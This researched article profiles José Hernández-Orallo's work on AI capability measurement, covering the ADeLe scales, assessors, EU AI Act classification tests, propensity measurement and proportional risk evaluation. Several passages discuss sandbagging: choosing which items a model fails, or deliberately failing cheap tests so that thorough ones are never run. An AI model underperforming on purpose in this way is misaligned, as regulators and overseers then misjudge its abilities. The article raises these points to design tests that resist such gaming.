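On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama tells successes from failures as well as the demand-based assessor does. Training the Llama takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the demand-based assessor takes four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings exist. The demand-based assessor's lead grows on unfamiliar material, probably because the wording of chemistry questions helps little with questions about law, whereas the demand scales apply to both.

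The demand-based assessor did less well with reasoning models. For o1, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The fine-tuned Llama's AUROC for o1 on the new benchmarks was almost the same, at 0.70, but the demand-based assessor's probabilities for o1 were still much better calibrated. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the battery, which does not cover every combination of demands and has few items hard enough to make the strongest models fail.

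The assessor can predict success without using all 18 scales. With only six of its 19 inputs, it reached 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as good as with the full set. With only atypicality, volume and unguessability, it reached 0.74 on familiar tasks. Success on current benchmarks therefore depends in good part on how long, unusual or guessable the items are. The strongest reason for keeping the other scales is that they help explain why a model fails.

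Some announcements have oversimplified the results. Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting performance on new tasks, and in AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, co-author Fernando Martínez-Plumed puts it at "around 90%". The closest figure in the 2025 version is the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which applies to familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. A percentage would also need a baseline. Because o1 answered 84% of the items correctly, always predicting that it would succeed would be 84% accurate.

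Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues proposed assessors in 2022. The same year, he and other co-authors trained a small language model to predict a larger one's failures, and it identified nearly half of them before the larger model ran. This work belongs to a research programme called Predictable AI, whose proponents argue that anticipating a system's failures matters more than raising its average score when mistakes have serious consequences.

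Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 items right, but nobody can tell which ten are wrong. Another gets 80 right, but an assessor flags 18 of its 20 failures and raises no false alarms. A user who trusts the unflagged answers will accept ten errors from the first model and two from the second. PredictaBoard, a benchmark that Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and others introduced in 2025, applies this idea by evaluating a language model together with a method for predicting its results.

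### How ADeLe differs from item response theory

Psychometricians already have a way to place test-takers and items on one scale. Item response theory, in its simplest form, gives the chance of success as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, it is 73%. Analysts estimate both values from a table of who got which items right.

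ADeLe borrows the S-shaped curve and the 50% rule, but takes difficulty from the rubrics. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses the ADeLe scales, calls this a "criterion-referenced approach" because written criteria define the demands. ADeLe can therefore estimate a system's abilities from that system's results alone.

Estimates from item response theory have the same weakness as a machine IQ, because they depend on which systems are in the table. Analysts often set the group's average ability to zero, so adding several strong models lowers the other models' scores. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar problem with factor analysis, a technique for finding common causes behind test results. One study of language models found three underlying factors, while another a few months later found one, probably because it used different models. Standard item response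 theory also can't predict results on an item that no system has attempted.

But deriving difficulty from results has an advantage over using rubrics. If an item looks easy but nearly every model fails it, item response theory will classify it as hard, while a rubric may not. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in ADeLe. Two phrasings of one question would normally get the same demand levels, even if a model answers one correctly and fails the other.

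### Limits and later uses

ADeLe's first version covers only text, and the team excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones. It therefore provides little information about AI agents that carry out long jobs, or about robots. Most of its items also require no social or spatial ability, because few of the source benchmarks test either.

GPT-4o rated the items, helped filter them, helped mark the answers, and was one of the 15 models tested. It was the most predictable of the 15 on familiar tasks, so its ratings may reflect what is difficult for GPT-4o in particular. Any such effect is probably small, since Llama-3.1-405B was nearly as predictable, with an AUROC of 0.87.

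Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their rubrics creates an opportunity for cheating. A developer who wanted a model to seem weaker than it is could use the rubrics to choose which items it should fail, giving it a low but believable profile.

Other researchers have started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, again with ratings from GPT-4o, to select small subsets of benchmarks that cost less to run. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on ADeLe to study propensities. The 15 models in the original study are now old. Microsoft says that GPT-5 also shows gains over standard models, including at interpreting what users intend, but gives no figures.

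The scales were already too short in early 2025, when the best models had estimated abilities above 5 on some of them. The team proposes extending a scale without changing existing ratings by adding a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, for items that the current one rates 5+. The definition of the levels would be a problem because an item at level 10 would need a group of ten billion people to make one success likely, which is more people than are alive.

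## How has he applied measurement to EU law and AI risk?

Before the EU had an AI Act, Hernández-Orallo worked with researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, to study which jobs AI might affect. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) linked 59 common work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and linked those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. Matching tasks directly to benchmarks would have missed any task for which nobody had yet built an AI application. If checking invoices depends on attention and search, for example, AI research on attention and search is relevant to it, even if nobody has tested AI on invoices.

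In rough groups, the 14 abilities are:

- **Perception and movement:** visual processing; auditory processing; sensorimotor interaction; navigation
- **Thinking:** memory processes; attention and search; planning and sequential decision-making; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; quantitative and logical reasoning
- **Language:** comprehension and compositional expression; communication
- **Self and others:** emotion and self-control; mind modelling and social interaction; metacognition and confidence assessment

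Tolan and colleagues found that AI might affect some jobs that earlier waves of automation had not. They also found that some of the abilities attracting the most AI research, such as visual and auditory processing, mattered for tasks that used relatively little labour. But they measured research activity, not how capable AI systems were. The study also predates ChatGPT, so its picture of AI research is out of date. The list of abilities has dated less, and it was used again when the JRC needed help with the AI Act.

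### When is a model "general-purpose"?

Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act does not say how to test for either.

Hernández-Orallo was the first author of a preliminary JRC study of the question in 2024. The JRC then recruited 15 outside experts, who produced six reports. In one of them, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), Hernández-Orallo and three co-authors propose a test based on ADeLe.

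Testers would first settle exactly what they are testing, including any tools the model can use, since a calculator or web search can greatly extend its abilities. They would rule out models that can't follow flexible instructions, then measure the rest in four of the 14 domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues consider these four a minimum, but accept that others could defend a different choice. They leave out sensorimotor interaction, for instance, because many demanding mental tasks do not require a body.

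In each domain, a model's score is its ability on the ADeLe scale. Burden and colleagues want to calibrate the levels of that scale by testing people, which the ADeLe team had not done. A few dozen answers per item would be enough to check the lower levels, but checking an item that 1 in 100,000 people can solve would take around 100,000 participants. For the hardest items, they suggest extrapolating from easier ones or recruiting experts.

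They did not do this calibration for the 15 models they assessed, whose scores come directly from the ADeLe results. This makes any pass mark hard to interpret. If the levels had their intended meaning, a pass mark of 4 would require a model to handle items that fewer than one person in a thousand can solve, far more than "competently" suggests.

### Combining the scores

The last step is to turn the domain scores into one decision, for example by averaging them. The decision can depend on the type of average. If one model scores (4, 4, 4, 4) and another scores (7, 7, 1, 1), both have an arithmetic mean of 4. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is 4 for the first model but about 2.6 for the second. The harmonic mean, which divides four by the sum of 1/score, is 1.75 for the second model. With a pass mark of 3, the uneven model would count as general-purpose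 under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two.

The arithmetic mean therefore lets great strength in two domains hide near-helplessness in the others. This is a poor fit for a law about "significant generality". For real models, though, the choice made little difference:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
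| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

Burden and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean may be reasonable because it is the simplest choice. That holds only while models remain balanced, and a developer could build a lopsided one. The harmonic mean would take no extra effort to calculate.

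The pass mark matters much more. Eight of the 15 models would count as general-purpose at 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5, whichever of the three averages is used. Burden and colleagues suggest that 4.0 matches people's intuitions and give GPT-4o as an example of a model that would qualify. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table, so it would narrowly fail, while a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would pass. This is probably because the four domains include reasoning but none of ADeLe's knowledge scales, on which small distilled models do worse.

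The other option is to mark each domain as a pass or a fail and require a certain number of passes. With a pass mark of 4, the uneven model above passes two of the four domains, so it would qualify if the rule required two passes but not three. Burden and colleagues mention requiring three out of four as one possibility.

They deliberately left the threshold for the authorities to set, and their report does not represent the Commission's position. Their single score combines ability and generality, which Hernández-Orallo's 2021 measure keeps separate. Combining them is defensible here because the legal definition requires both competence and range.

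### Ability or training compute?

The Commission's own guidelines, published in 2025, rely on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Compute has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. A company that wants to avoid the Act's duties also has a reason to make its model do badly on an ability test, but a bad result would not change the amount of compute it had used. Burden and colleagues recognise that companies could do this deliberately and recommend controlled testing with restricted access to the test items.

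The case for testing abilities is that the law describes them. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the definition on a model's "key functional characteristics", in particular its generality. Compute is only a proxy for these, since a company could use a great deal of it on a model that does one narrow job.

The Act also uses size as a proxy. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and developers have trained it in the usual way on a large amount of data. Llama-3.2-1B is about that size but scored only 1.61, while the distilled model with 14 billion parameters outscored a Llama model with 405 billion.

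Compute works better as a first filter than as a definition. Regulators could use it to decide which models to examine and save ability tests for disputed cases, where testing is easier to justify.

### When does a modified model become a new one?

When developers alter a model, their duties under the Act may depend on whether the result is a new model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose deciding this by measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. Further training, removing information and storing the model's numbers less precisely would all count as changes to the model, but better prompts and added tools would not, because they leave the model itself unaltered.

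They prefer to compare ability scores before and after the change, adding up the differences without regard to sign:

distance = Σ |new ability − old ability|

If a model goes from (4, 4, 4, 4) to (4.5, 4, 3.5, 4), the distance is 1, even though its average is still 4. With this sum, a developer can't avoid the threshold by making several small changes in the same direction, provided that regulators always compare the result with the original model.

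The alternative is to compare the two models' answers item by item. This detects narrow changes but depends more on the choice of benchmark. It can also mislead, because two models with the same abilities may fail different items. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indicators that are easier to measure, such as the compute or data used in the modification, but say that researchers would first have to show that these indicators predict changes in ability. They again set no threshold.

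The measure Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer can miss serious changes in a model's risks. Training a model on dangerous chemistry might barely affect its scores in four domains that exclude specialist knowledge. Training it to stop refusing harmful requests might not change the scores either. They acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, and they suggest adding propensities to the comparison in future work.

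### Measuring what a system tends to do

Measuring propensities requires different mathematics from measuring abilities, because more ability never makes success less likely, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Daniel Romero-Alvarado, Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. An overcautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

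The team gives each item an "ideal band" from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. If θ is the strength of the system's propensity, its chance of success is:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The first σ term falls when the propensity is too weak, and the second falls when it is too strong. The number *a* controls how sharply they fall, and A makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. In the money example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the paper's standard settings, a system at −1 is certain to choose well, one at 1 has about a 54% chance, and one at 2 has about a 17% chance. If *u* is infinite, so that the propensity can never be too strong, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

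The team tested twelve models on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge). They used prompts to push each model towards one extreme or the other, in steps from −3 to +3. In most cases the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. GPT-4o was harder to push on introversion, where the correlation was 0.60. Some models had strong tendencies without any prompting. Llama 3.2, for example, was extremely risk-seeking, scoring −2.79 on risk aversion.

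Adding propensities to ADeLe's demand levels improved the team's predictions of success only slightly. On questions that often had no answer in the text provided, AUROC typically rose by 0.02 or 0.03. On six ordinary benchmarks, it rose by 0.019 when the assessor had not seen the benchmark before and by almost nothing when it had. The use of prompts also limits the findings, because a model told to act recklessly may not behave like one that became reckless in training. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor guide to what an AI agent would do over a long task. The team expects propensities to matter more for agents but has not yet tested this.

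In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published a larger set of materials in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, with rubrics and 8,376 test items for 28 propensities, including need for power, altruism and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote each item with an intended band of levels, and GPT-5.1 then assigned each item a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the items to measure any AI system.

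### How much testing can a regulator demand?

Better tests of abilities and propensities still cost money, and EU law limits the burden that regulators can impose. Hernández-Orallo was one of 22 authors of a *Science* paper on this problem, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which came out of workshops held by the Commission's AI Office. The paper applies the EU's principle of proportionality, under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It presents the authors' views, not the Commission's.

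A suitable test must provide enough information about a specific risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in a model's performance, and follow good measurement practice. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is equally informative. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

Mougan and colleagues use the example of a criminal who wants AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. One cheap test, HonestCyberEval, shows the model which sections of code contain the flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in practice, but passing is only weak evidence that it would succeed. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could start with the cheap test and demand the others only if the model passes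 it or there are other signs of danger.

This would save developers of weak models a lot of money. But it works only if the model performs as well as it can, and a model that deliberately failed the cheap test could avoid the thorough ones. Mougan and colleagues also compare the three tests only in words. They have no common measure of how informative or burdensome a test is, and they list finding one as an open research problem.

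Whoever runs a test can still choose which results to publish. *PREP-Eval*, which Hernández-Orallo wrote with Carro, Burnell and colleagues, presents a protocol to address this. The paper points out that AI companies say little about why they report certain benchmarks or whether they ran others. Drug companies could once similarly withhold poor results, but most countries now require them to register clinical trial plans in advance.

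PREP-Eval has six phases. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan. They submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before they collect data, analyse it and draw conclusions. They can change the plan, but their final report has to explain how and why. An outsider could then see, for example, that a company had planned to report five benchmarks and published only the best three.

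The benefit depends on who can see the plan, and Carro and colleagues let evaluators keep it private. They applied the protocol to five existing studies and one imaginary case. These examples show how to fill in the protocol, but they cannot show whether it reduces selective reporting.

### His public views on risk and regulation

On his website, Hernández-Orallo lists himself as a signatory of two open letters about AI risk from 2023. The first, in March, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The second, in May, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His research gives some support to a more limited worry, since the 2024 reliability study found that people often miss models' mistakes. But neither that study nor ADeLe estimates the chance of a catastrophe or shows whether a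 six-month pause would reduce it.

He supported the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, and submitted two sets of suggested improvements. His role became official on 1 June 2026, when the European Commission announced a 60-member scientific panel that includes him and Pacchiardi. According to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel advises on classifying models, evaluating them and identifying systemic risks. Much of his recent work is on these subjects. The panel can also warn the AI Office about dangerous models, and the Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models.

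Panel members serve for two years in a personal capacity and declare their interests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* discloses that OpenAI supports Hernández-Orallo's research through a grant to a Cambridge programme, and that the propensities project benefited from a Microsoft grant. Both companies provide models that the panel may have to consider.

In November 2026, after winning the Aritmel prize, he told VRAIN that the opportunities of AI are greater than the risks "if we do things well" (translated from Spanish). He wants "reasonable regulation" that does not limit growth, and he warned against waiting until something serious happens. He thinks AI already poses problems for cybersecurity and could also pose problems for biological security.

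He praised the EU's lead on regulation but said it would not be enough without agreement between the major powers, because competition could push safety aside. He urged the public to demand such an agreement from their governments. His methods could help enforce one, since countries that agreed to limit dangerous abilities would need a shared way to measure those abilities. He has no special evidence on the political question of whether rival governments would sign it.
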